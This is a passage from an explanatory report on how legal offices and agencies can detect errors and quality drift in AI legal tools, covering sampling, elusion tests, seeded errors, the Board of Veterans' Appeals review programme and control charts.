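Changes to the stored documents are harder to spot. Suppose a firm reorganises the index that its research tool searches and accidentally omits last year's appeal judgments. The tool will keep producing polished memos with real citations, but they will lack recent authorities. Agencies can make similar mistakes with data, as HMRC did when its travel search covered five years instead of 12 months.

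Errors in a test can also make a model's output look worse than it is. Simpson and colleagues reported that GPT-5.3 had answered three of 11 insurance questions correctly. They later found that their software had cut off some answers before the model finished and counted the empty responses as errors. The corrected score was seven of 11.

### When the law changes and the answer does not

A legal tool that stays the same can become less accurate when the law changes. A language model may repeat an old rule even if its training text included the new one, because decades of judgments under the old rule may greatly outnumber discussions of its replacement.

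In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three systems on 60 questions about Indian contract law. Fifty concerned established principles. The last ten were mostly about specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Judges once had discretion over whether to grant this remedy, but since a 2018 amendment they should normally grant it, subject to exceptions. Each system had to give a verdict, cite its authority and rate its own confidence from 1 to 10. A wrong answer with a rating of at least 9 counted as a high-confidence error.

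| System | Established principles | Specific performance | High-confidence errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 46 of 50 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 60 (6.7%) |
| Perplexity | 40 of 50 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 60 (15.0%) |
| Meta AI | 36 of 50 | 5 of 10 | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |

The percentages in the last column are shares of all the questions. The shares are higher among each system's wrong answers alone. ChatGPT was highly confident in four of its seven errors, Perplexity in nine of 14, and Meta AI in all 19. An office that sent only Meta AI's low-confidence answers to a reviewer would have caught none of its errors. The prompt may have inflated the confidence ratings, because it told each system to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

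One question was whether the amendment applied to contracts made before 2018. India's Supreme Court had ruled in 2022 that it did not, but recalled that judgment in 2024. Meta AI's answer treated the matter as settled, with a self-rated confidence of 10. Perplexity's answer to another question included a made-up seven-day period for fixing a breach, where the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice.

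The results fit the idea that old law crowds out new law, but they are weak evidence for it. Each system scored only one question lower on specific performance than on the hardest established topic, damages. At least one of the last ten questions was about older law, and the others may have been difficult for other reasons. John and colleagues could see only the answers, so they present their explanation as a hypothesis. They also tested each system at only one point in time, so the results cannot show a decline.

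Access to current sources does not necessarily solve the problem. In the Vals AI study, ChatGPT's sources scored better than those of the legal products only on questions that needed the latest guidance, apparently because it searched the open web. But Perplexity also searched the web for the Indian questions and got four of the last ten wrong. Rules written into ordinary code also go out of date unless someone updates them.

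The second part of the Indian study surveyed 380 law students but did not test whether they could catch the errors. About 79% said they had encountered a citation invented by AI, and 71% had received no formal training on the ethical use of AI. Students who had seen several fake citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none. Seeing fake citations may make students more careful, but students may also find more of them because they are already careful. Looking for fake cases would not catch an answer based on a real case that is no longer good law.

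### When the mix of cases changes

Most tools are better at some kinds of work than others. The overall error rate is an average, weighted by how much of each kind the office does:

e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here each w is the share of cases of one type and each e is the error rate for that type. The overall error rate can rise even if the rate for every type stays the same.

In the Vals AI study, scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT showed no difference. Suppose a tool scores 80 on questions about one jurisdiction and 66 on questions about several. If 7% of a firm's questions involve several jurisdictions, as in the study, the average is 79. If the firm opens a cross-border practice and that share rises to 50%, the average falls to 73 with the same software.

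The mix of questions may also explain part of a dispute over the 42% accuracy that Magesh and colleagues measured for Westlaw's tool. In Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), the company said its own testing, based on how customers used the tool, showed accuracy of about 90%. Customers may ask easier questions than researchers looking for weaknesses do. But the company may also have used a more generous definition of accuracy, so the questions alone may not explain the gap.

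A tool's early success can also change the mix of questions it receives. A firm may start by using it for simple questions, then give it harder ones as lawyers come to trust it, which raises the error rate.

### How errors pass from one step to the next

A workflow with many steps can produce poor results even when each step is very accurate. If a file passes through ten independent steps and each is correct 98% of the time, the chance that all ten are correct is:

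0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

In a ten-step workflow where each step is independently correct 98% of the time, about 18% of files will contain at least one error. If accuracy falls to 97% at every step, a change that would be hard to notice at any one of them, the share of error-free files drops from 82% to 74%. Adding steps has a similar effect. A five-step version with 98% accuracy per step would produce about 90% error-free files, so an office that automates five more steps can lower its quality without any component getting worse.

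In practice, the steps are rarely independent, because errors tend to occur in the same difficult files, such as one with a badly scanned payslip that causes errors at every step. If each of the ten steps failed on 2% of files, 98% of files would come out clean if the steps all failed on the same files, and 80% if they all failed on different ones. The 82% figure is therefore close to the worst case if 98% is each step's average success rate over all files. But it is correct if 98% is the success rate on files with no earlier errors, which is what a test with clean inputs usually measures.

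Dependence also makes the bad files worse. A reviewer who compared the warehouse worker's refusal letter with the calculation behind it would find no discrepancy, because both used the same wrong date.

Alexander warns that early errors can carry through research, analysis and drafting, but does not say how often this happens. Jarmak, who reviewed evidence on AI systems that write software, concludes that how a fault spreads depends on how the steps are connected. A simple pipeline passes errors on to later steps, while a shared system can contain them if it records where each item came from and whether anyone has verified it. This probably applies to legal files too, but the evidence comes from another field.

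### When machine output becomes a source

Errors can also pass from one case to another. In 2023, New York judge Kevin Castel sanctioned lawyers who had cited fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, and attached one of the fakes, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion as a warning. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both imported the full text of the fake case and linked its citations, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with an image.

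The damage was small. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer and described the danger of invented cases. But *Varghese* was the most famous fake case in the United States and had a warning printed across it, while an ordinary mistake in a firm's own files would get much less attention. If a lawyer saves an AI-drafted lease with the wrong notice period as a template, 40 later leases may repeat the error. A reviewer who compares a new lease with the template will find the same notice period in both and may be reassured.

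Repeated editing could cause a similar decline within one document. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of machine edits has a 1% chance of changing the meaning of a particular clause, and nobody compares the result with the original. After 20 rounds, the chance that the clause has changed is about 18%. Researchers could measure the real rate on contracts by adapting the method in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), which included feeding a model's previous answer back into its next prompt.

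### When the standard of marking changes

An error rate depends on what the grader counts as an error. Many developers now use a model judge, a language model that grades the output of another system. Thomson Reuters (2024) describes one that compared a tool's answer about a contract with a lawyer's. The lawyer's short answer was "Yes, with 30 days' prior written notice". The tool's was "Yes, with notice", though it gave the period elsewhere. The judge rated the difference as minor and passed the answer. A lawyer might count it as an error, because a client who reads only the first line would miss the notice period.

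Suppose that out of 100 answers, five are plainly wrong and ten others have omissions that only a strict judge would count as errors. A lenient judge reports an error rate of 5%, and a strict one reports 15%. If an office switches from the lenient judge to the strict one, its recorded error rate will triple even though the answers haven't changed. Switching the other way could hide a real decline in quality.

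A legal office that uses an AI model to grade output may not know when that model has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o to grade AI agents and measured how strongly its preferences influenced them. The effect was large in eight runs in May and zero in all eight runs in June, although the procedure and dated model name were the same. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, which is too confident because the software around a fixed model can also change. This is a single case from outside the law, but it suggests that an office needs to regularly recheck the model's grades against grades given by people.

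People also change their standards. After HMRC let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone, anyone judging the travel data by the share of claimants found ineligible would have seen a decline, probably in part because the standard of proof was easier.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause leaves a different trace, which an office will see only if it keeps dated records of its outputs, errors and system changes.

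| Cause | Trace | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the model | The same questions get different answers from a date when the office changed nothing | Repeated tests on legal-style rules, with the cause inferred |
| The office changes a prompt, tool or index | The number or type of errors changes on a date in the office's own records | Direct comparisons on rules and contract clauses |
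| The law changes | Errors cluster in matters under the new rule | One small test of Indian law at a single point in time |
| The mix of cases changes | The overall rate moves while the rate for each type of case stays level | Differences between types of legal research question |
| Errors carry over between steps | Several mistakes in one file have the same origin | Arithmetic and research on coding systems |
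| Machine output becomes a source | The same mistake appears in unrelated files | One episode in two legal databases |
| The standard of marking changes | Old outputs get different marks when someone grades them again | HMRC's enquiries, and one model judge outside the law |

The best evidence from legal tasks is on how prompts and case types affect output quality, because researchers compared results directly, but even those comparisons used test questions. None of the AI studies followed the real output of a law firm, court or agency for months and counted errors before and after a change, so the size of the drift in everyday legal work is unknown.

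Several causes can also act at once. If a firm installs a new model, rewrites its prompts and starts a new type of work in the same week, it cannot tell from the timing alone which change affected quality. Running the old questions through the new model with the old prompts would help to separate the causes, provided the firm has kept those questions and prompts.

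## How can a sample show how many errors get through?

An office needs to know its current error rate before it can notice a change. Rechecking every output could use up most of the time the software saved, so the office has to check a sample and estimate from it how many errors the rest contain. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on how the office picks the cases and who checks them.

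### Choosing and checking the cases

Suppose an agency issues 10,000 benefit decisions a month and can recheck 200. If it picks the 200 at random, each decision has the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate in all 10,000. A live sample is a random selection taken from current work and checked in full. Rechecking only the decisions that claimants complained about would not give a fair estimate, because those decisions are more likely than the others to be wrong and exclude every error that nobody noticed.

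A sample meant to estimate how many errors reach claimants should come from signed decisions rather than the software's drafts. If 5% of the drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 200 drafts will contain about 10 errors, while 200 signed decisions will contain about two.

The person checking should also reach an answer from the file before seeing the machine's. The Greek teachers who left unfair marks partly uncorrected had seen the proposed mark first, and a checker who sees the software's answer first may also undercorrect, and so undercount its errors. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recommend blind checking for litigation documents. The checkers then review each case where they disagreed with the original decision, and may change their answer if they log the change. This second pass corrects the checkers' own mistakes, but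 it can also lead them to defer to the original decision, so an office should report the error rate both before and after it.

The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of cases the office checks and very little on its total caseload. A random sample of about 385 gives a margin of error of at most five percentage points at 95% confidence, whether it comes from 100,000 decisions or ten million. "95% confidence" means that if the office repeated the sampling many times and each time took the range from the estimate minus the margin of error to the estimate plus it, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true rate.

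### When the sample contains no errors

A clean sample does not prove that the work is free of errors. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that 300 random ones are all correct is:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the error rate were above 1%, a sample of 300 cases would be error-free less than one time in twenty. An error-free sample therefore lets the office say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three, because the highest plausible error rate after n error-free cases is roughly 3 ÷ n.

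| Cases checked, none wrong | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong decisions per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 150 | 2% | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed how to interpret a sample with no errors in a 1983 medical article, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", which *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites. A law firm that tries a research tool on 30 questions and finds no mistakes has ruled out only a very bad tool. A single error among 300 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

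The rule assumes that the checker would have spotted every error. If she catches only 80% of them, finding none in 300 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.25%. A sample also cannot identify the wrong decisions among those nobody checked. In *How law firms can truly know if AI works*, Grange quotes a lawyer who would still check every answer from a tool that was 99% accurate, because there is no way to know which 1% are wrong. A sample can help a firm decide whether checking every answer is worthwhile, but it cannot replace checking a brief that is about to go to court.

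### Estimating what a search missed

In US litigation, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests. A company may hold millions of files, so its lawyers use software to separate the probably relevant ones from the rest, which nobody reads. The elusion test estimates how many relevant documents are among the unread files.

Suppose the lawyers have found 5,400 relevant documents and discarded 100,000. They read a random 1,500 of the discarded ones and find nine that are relevant. The elusion rate is 9 ÷ 1,500, or 0.6%, which implies about 600 missed documents in the whole pile. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found, is then:

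recall = found ÷ (found + missed) = 5,400 ÷ 6,000 = 90%

Nine is a small number, and another random sample might easily have contained five or 14. The 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.27% to 1.14%, which corresponds to roughly 270 to 1,140 missed documents. Recall could therefore be between about 83% and 95%.

A low elusion rate can accompany poor recall if the discarded pile is large. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example in which lawyers find 10 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500, almost the same result as above. But this sample comes from 491,500 discarded documents, so they estimate that about 3,290 of the 10,000 relevant documents were missed. Recall is only 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. That interval is too narrow, because it treats the total of 10,000 as known when it came from an earlier sample.

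The test also samples only the unread pile, so it can't detect mistakes in the documents that people reviewed. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overstate recall, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well. If the lawyers in the first example had read another 600 relevant documents and wrongly marked them irrelevant, the test would still give a recall of 90%, when the true figure would be 82%.

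An agency can use the same method when staff review only the cases its software flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 50 errors, suppose the software flags a fifth of the cases. A random 200 of the 800 unflagged cases would contain about five errors if the flagged cases held 60% of all errors, and about 11 if they held only 10%. Counts this small could be similar by chance, so the agency might need to combine several months of samples to tell whether the flags were working.

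### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who check the same files can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught 10 of the 20 errors that the first had found, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors. If her 15 are half of the total, there are about 30:

total errors ≈ (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

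Together they found 25 different errors, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With lists this short, chance could move the estimated total by about seven in either direction, although the total can't be lower than the 25 already found.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently, so that an error one of them finds is no easier or harder for the other to find. In practice, some errors are obvious and others are nearly invisible to everyone. Both reviewers find the obvious ones, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. If the files also contained 20 omitted precedents that neither reviewer could have noticed, the true total would be 50, but the formula would still give 30. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum.

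The formula can instead give too high a total if the reviewers have different specialities. If one mostly checks citations and the other mostly checks facts, they will find few of the same errors even if they miss very little.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places among the outputs to see whether reviewers catch it. If an office plants 50 and reviewers catch 40, their detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% interval from about 66% to 90%. The office can then estimate how many real errors got through. If the reviewers caught 24 real errors in the same batch, it contained about 30 and they missed about six.

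This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The office should plant each type of error separately and calculate a rate for each, since reviewers who catch invented cases may still miss omissions. It also needs to keep a list of the planted errors and have someone remove any that reviewers miss, because a planted error that reached a court would be as harmful as a real one.

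Researchers tried the method on a language model in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025). They put deliberate errors into data they had extracted from published studies and asked the model to review it. The model made some useful suggestions and confidently cited page numbers, but it detected few of the planted errors. Someone who judged it only by its comments could have thought it a competent reviewer. The test involved one model in one project and did not include human reviewers, but an office that plans to have one AI system check another's work could run a similar test first.

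One example with human reviewers is Axon's Draft One, which writes a first draft of a police report from body-camera audio. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, describes a safeguard that leaves blanks in the draft that the officer must fill in. In *Reporting Live*, an interview about the product, Axon's representative says that police departments can also have obvious errors inserted, which officers must remove before submitting the report.

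An officer who removes an absurd sentence has probably read it. But the same officer might accept a plausible mistake, such as the wrong person's name beside a real quotation, so the feature tests whether officers are paying attention more than whether their reports are accurate. Outsiders would also have trouble measuring the real errors. EFF, a digital rights group, found that Draft One saved neither its original draft nor later edited versions, so nobody could compare them with the final report to see what the officer had corrected.

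### Validation in litigation

Lawyers had a reason to measure their searches long before language models. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%. The lawyers saw only the documents they had found, so they couldn't tell how many they had missed.

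In 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a federal court in New York became the first to approve the use of machine learning to find relevant documents in a lawsuit. The software learned from documents that lawyers had marked as relevant or irrelevant and ranked the rest. The court gave its approval partly because of the planned quality checks, and said it could not decide when the search should stop until the lawyers had trained the software and verified its results.

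Later courts have asked for evidence without agreeing on a standard. In litigation against Uber in 2024, a court ordered disclosure of recall and of the share of documents that were relevant, but set no minimum for either. That year, in a case about social media and teenagers, another court told each party to take reasonable steps to validate its review but did not specify a method. In a dispute between a health insurer and the pharmacy chain Walgreens, the validation worksheet also covered how important the missed documents were, which is sensible because one missed email can matter more than 500 missed newsletters.

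Parties also argue about the statistics. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 California dispute summarised by the law firm Sidley, they disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion. The plaintiffs wanted samples with 98% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, while the defendants proposed 95% and five points. By the usual formula, the plaintiffs' standard requires about 3,380 documents and the defendants' about 385.

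Even 385 documents may be too few to estimate recall within five points, because the sample needs about 385 *relevant* documents, as Ahmadia and colleagues explain. If only 2% of the collection is relevant, finding that many would mean reading more than 19,000 documents. They therefore reject a fixed pass mark such as 75% or 80% recall and argue that the target should depend on what is at stake. The federal rules require a reasonable search in proportion to the case, not a perfect one. This flexibility benefits the side that did the searching, and three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software. But a strict target would also be unfair in a small case where measuring recall cost more than the claim was worth.

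### Do the same tests work for language models?

With a language model, lawyers describe what is relevant in a written prompt instead of marking thousands of examples. Ahmadia and colleagues see this as a new way to sort documents within an established procedure, so they keep its tests. Lawyers refine the prompt on a small set of documents, test it on a random sample of about 1,000 before running it on the rest, and take another sample at the end. The person who writes the prompt should not see the test documents. Otherwise, the prompt may fit them better than the whole collection.

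*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) reaches similar conclusions about using language models to screen scientific papers. It recommends a random validation sample and a full table of right and wrong decisions. The people affected by the consequences should also set a limit on missed evidence in advance, because a team that has already paid for a tool may find almost any result acceptable. If the model cannot meet the limit and there is no clear way to improve the prompt, people should do the screening.

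A 2026 dispute shows how easily a sample can support the wrong comparison. The law firm Redgrave tested two Relativity products, a language model and an older machine-learning tool, on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. An expert read a random 1,000 of them and marked 73 as relevant. Redgrave reported that the language model found 87.7% of those 73 and the older tool 64.4%.

In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the two figures measured different things. Redgrave had counted every document the language model selected but, for the older tool, only the documents that junior contract lawyers also marked as relevant.

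| Documents counted as found | Recall, older tool | Recall, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Redgrave's original comparison | 64.4% | 87.7% |
| Only those the contract lawyers also marked relevant | 64% | 59.5% |
| Everything the tool selected | 97.2% | 88% |

The language model's lead disappears when the tools are compared on equal terms, but the last row makes the older tool look better than it is. That tool had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, and a selection of three-quarters of the files would naturally include most of the relevant ones. The difference in the middle row is about three documents out of 73, which could easily be due to chance. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the two products are comparable. They also report that an older method of their own did as well as the language model after training on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, so they too have a stake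 in the argument.

This was one case with one set of prompts, which Redgrave has kept confidential. It is good evidence that lawyers can test a language model with existing methods, but weak evidence about how well such models perform elsewhere. The methods also fit document review better than legal drafting, because a document is, at least in principle, either relevant or not, while a memo can be wrong in several ways at once.

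### The accuracy rate at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Random selection is not enough if the checkers count the wrong thing. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides veterans' appeals about their benefits, mostly for disability. In 1998 it set up a programme in which staff attorneys reviewed a random sample of its judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme's stated goals were to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of cases that a higher court sent back.

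Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used the random selection as a natural experiment. They had records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, of which the Board had selected between 5% and 10% for review. Because the drafts were chosen at random, reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in other respects. If the review worked, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, or the court should have returned fewer of them. Ho and colleagues found no appreciable effect on appeals or returns.

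For more than a decade, the Board had nevertheless reported accuracy of between 91% and 95%. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works, the reviewers used an extremely deferential definition of error. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

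This shows that the reviewers and the court were applying different standards. It does not necessarily mean that three-quarters of the Board's decisions were wrong, because veterans are more likely to appeal the doubtful ones. If they appealed 10 of every 100 "error-free" decisions and the court returned seven, the known failures would be 7% of those decisions, not 70%.

The reported accuracy also helps explain why the review had no effect. If the attorneys found errors in only 5% to 9% of the drafts, they could improve at most that share, even if the judges made every correction. Stricter reviewing would have allowed more corrections but lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because its two goals conflicted. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader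 and colleagues go further and argue that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. Ames once ran the review office, so he knew the programme from inside, but he is also defending a reform he designed.

Later evidence suggests that the problem outlasted the study. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the reviewers looked for errors that officials called "undebatable". In the 2022 financial year, they found such errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer appeals procedure, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Over the four years to 2022, the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed.

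About three-quarters of the recorded reasons for sending cases back were that the Board had explained its findings inadequately. Board officials told the auditors that the law does not define an adequate explanation, which gives the court broad freedom to return cases, and that many go back through mediation without a judge examining them. This is a reasonable defence of the Board's judges but a weaker one of the accuracy rate, since a veteran whose case goes back has to wait for another decision even if the fault was debatable.

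The Board also sampled drafts instead of finished decisions, and judges were free to ignore the reviewers. Curda found that nobody checked whether the judges had corrected the drafts, so the Board did not know how many errors reached veterans. One official calculated the accuracy rate for the newer appeals by hand, and nobody checked the result. The Board had also lost the original data for two of the four years.

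None of these decisions came from software, but an agency could easily repeat the mistake with an automated system. If the agency's checkers count only errors that no reasonable person could dispute, it can report 95% accuracy even though many of its decisions would fail on appeal.

### When lawyers disagree about the answer

The Board's deferential standard had a reasonable basis, because equally competent officials can review the same evidence and decide differently. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) notes that the veterans' department accepted this. If an auditor counted every such difference as an error, the error rate would measure how often officials disagreed with the auditor.

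Reviewers often disagree even about whether a document is relevant. In the Redgrave data, the contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents that the lawyers considered relevant. Of the documents that either side marked as relevant, they agreed on about a third. Cormack and Grossman report agreement of 16% to 35% in earlier comparisons of professional reviewers. When one archivist judged the same records twice, his agreement with himself was 60% to 81% on this measure.

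These differences limit what any test can show. Since the contract lawyers rejected a third of the expert's relevant documents, no tool whose results they screened could have scored much above 66%. At its stricter setting, the language model reached 42% agreement with the expert, more than the lawyers did. That may mean it was more accurate, or only that the person who wrote its prompt thought more like the expert.

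Disagreement can also distort the two-reviewer estimate. Suppose two lawyers check 300 decisions, and one finds six errors and the other 15, with five in common. The formula gives 18 errors in total, two of them missed by both. But if the second lawyer is simply stricter, the first may have seen the second's 10 extra "errors" and thought them acceptable. The lawyers need to settle which findings are errors before anyone uses the formula.

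When the two lawyers cannot agree, an office can report a range. In this example, both lawyers consider five decisions wrong and at least one considers 16 wrong, so the sample's error rate is between 1.7% and 5.3%. An office that reports only the lower figure makes the same choice as the Board. The higher figure includes decisions that a court might well uphold. Publishing both, with a few examples of the disputed cases, lets a judge or client see how much the error rate depends on who marks the decisions.

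## How can a decline in quality be noticed in time?

To notice a decline, an office has to measure its error rate repeatedly and decide in advance how large a change should raise an alarm. It needs both a fixed reference set of cases with agreed correct answers, which it reruns through the system, and a live sample of cases from current work, which changes every week.

### Building a reference set

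An agency could build a reference set from 100 closed claims. Two lawyers would decide each claim independently, settle their differences, and record the correct answer with reasons. When the agency later tests a new model on the same claims, a difference in the results cannot come from harder cases.

Jarmak, writing about AI systems that produce software, recommends choosing each case for a reason, such as a failure that would be damaging if it recurred or a type of work the system does often. Ten nearly identical cases add little. The agency might include the warehouse worker's impossible dates, along with pairs of claimants who differ only in whether an exemption applies. Such pairs would expose a prompt edit that ends wrongful refusals by approving everyone. Since the agency has chosen many difficult cases, the system's score on the set is not an estimate of its everyday error rate.

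The agency should rerun the test set whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the search index, and also on a schedule, because a provider may change the model without notice. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so each case needs several attempts. A case that the system gets right 95% of the time will pass five attempts in a row only 77% of the time. Requiring five out of five on every case would block many good versions, so the agency might keep that rule for cases that test for the most serious errors.

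Jarmak advises writing down what counts as a pass before seeing any results, because otherwise staff can excuse a failure in a version they like. Staff should also keep the old version working so they can run it beside the new one. If both now fail a case that the old version used to pass, the cause is probably something they share, such as a damaged index.

A change in the law needs different treatment because the correct answers change too. If the work requirement for a benefit rises from 12 weeks to 16 in July, a test against an outdated reference set will count the old answer as correct and the new one as an error. The agency has to update the answers before it runs the test. It should also keep some claims from before July, because the old rule may still govern them.

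### When the reference set goes stale

A reference set can become less useful even if the law stays the same. New types of claim appear that it does not contain. Staff also adjust prompts until the familiar cases pass, which can raise the score without improving the handling of other claims.

Replacing old cases with new ones makes scores hard to compare. Jarmak suggests an overlap period in which the office runs both sets. If the same system scores 94% on the old set and 88% on the new one, the six-point gap comes from the cases, and 88% becomes the new baseline. Without the overlap, a manager might mistake the lower score for a decline in quality.

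Jarmak acknowledges that the research behind the advice to use a reference set supports repeated testing but does not show that a team's own test cases predict how reliable its system will be in use. The office therefore still needs to check live work, even when results on the reference set are good.

A live sample can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in the reference set. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe this at Netflix, where software writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a programme. People reviewing about 300 explanations a week found some that passed every required test but were confusing, and others that compared stand-up comedy specials with shared labels but very different cultural settings. The legal equivalent might be a letter that states the rule correctly but in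 a way the claimant could not understand.

### Setting an alarm with a control chart

A control chart plots the error rate over time, with limits that separate ordinary variation from a real change. Suppose an agency issues 5,000 decisions a week, checks a random 200 of them in full, and normally finds that 3% are wrong. By the formula in University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*, the upper limit is:

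upper limit = p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 0.03 + 3 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200) ≈ 6.6%

Here p is the normal error rate and n is the number of cases checked. In a sample of 200, the alarm goes off at 14 errors (7%) but not at 13 (6.5%). If the error rate has not changed, chance alone sets off the alarm about once in six years.

If the true error rate doubles to 6%, the average weekly sample contains 12 errors, which is still below the limit. The chance of finding at least 14, enough to trigger the alarm, is about 32% each week, so the alarm takes 3.2 weeks on average. At 150 extra faulty decisions a week, the agency makes nearly 500 before the alarm. There is also about a 5% chance that eight weeks will pass without an alarm, by which time the agency will have made 1,200 extra faulty decisions.

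A smaller decline can do more damage because it takes longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 4.5%, the alarm takes more than 14 weeks on average, and by then the agency has made about 1,080 extra faulty decisions. According to *To Compare Time-Weighted Graphs to Evaluate the Inclination of the Acetabular Component*, a paper on hip surgery, ordinary control charts generally work well for shifts of more than two standard deviations but poorly for shifts of between 0.5 and 1.5. In this example, one standard deviation is 1.2 percentage points, so a rise to 4.5% is a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations.

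These figures assume that staff check the sample in the same week and catch every error in it. If they finish two weeks late, a doubled error rate produces another 300 faulty decisions.

### Faster alarms and their costs

The simplest way to get a faster alarm is to lower the limit. If 11 errors were enough to trigger it, the agency would notice a doubling in about a week and a half, but it would also have a false alarm about twice a year. Checking 400 cases instead of 200 would be similarly fast without the extra false alarms, but it would require another 200 full checks every week.

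A cumulative-sum chart adds up the evidence from several weeks. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, explains that the reference value usually lies halfway between the normal level and the level the user wants to detect. For the agency, that is nine errors a week, halfway between six and 12. Each week, the agency adds that week's errors to a running total and subtracts nine. If the result is negative, the total returns to zero, so a long run of good weeks cannot hide a later decline. According to Bourazas (2026) in *Statistical Process Control*, the chart signals only when sustained deviations accumulate past its limit.

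Suppose the limit is six and the agency finds 11, 10 and 12 errors in three consecutive weeks. The running total goes from two to three to six, which raises an alarm in the third week. The ordinary chart would not have raised an alarm, because no single week reached 14.

The table compares these methods, along with a two-step check. If staff find at least 11 errors, they examine another 200 decisions from the same week, and they raise the alarm only if the second sample also contains at least 11 errors.

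| Method | Average time between false alarms | Delay if the rate rises to 6% | Delay if it rises to 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cases, alarm at 14 errors | 6 years | 3.2 weeks (480 extra errors) | 14.4 weeks (1,080) |
| 200 cases, alarm at 11 errors | 6 months | 1.5 weeks (230) | 3.4 weeks (260) |
| 400 cases, alarm at 23 errors | 7 years | 1.6 weeks (245) | 7.1 weeks (530) |
| 200 cases, cumulative sum | 8½ years | 2.6 weeks (400) | 9.4 weeks (710) |
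| 200 cases, then 200 more to confirm | 12 years | 2.3 weeks (345) | 11.8 weeks (885) |

The cumulative sum performs better than the ordinary chart on every measure and requires no extra checking. The two-step check detects a large decline slightly faster and a small one more slowly, and it needs a second sample only about twice a year while quality is stable. An agency whose errors cut off people's rent money might still prefer the lower limit and accept two false alarms a year.

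Hospitals have used cumulative sums for years, and *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives a version for surgery that updates after every case. If θ₀ is the normal error rate and θ₁ is the higher rate the user wants to detect, each error adds log(θ₁ ÷ θ₀) to the total and each correct decision adds log((1 − θ₁) ÷ (1 − θ₀)), which is negative. For a rise from 3% to 6%, an error adds 0.69 and a correct decision subtracts 0.03, so about 22 correct decisions cancel one error.

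However, *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* found a cumulative sum harder to interpret than an ordinary chart or a moving average that gives recent results more weight. A manager who does not understand an alarm may ignore it, so an office could plot the ordinary chart for discussion and calculate the cumulative sum in the background.

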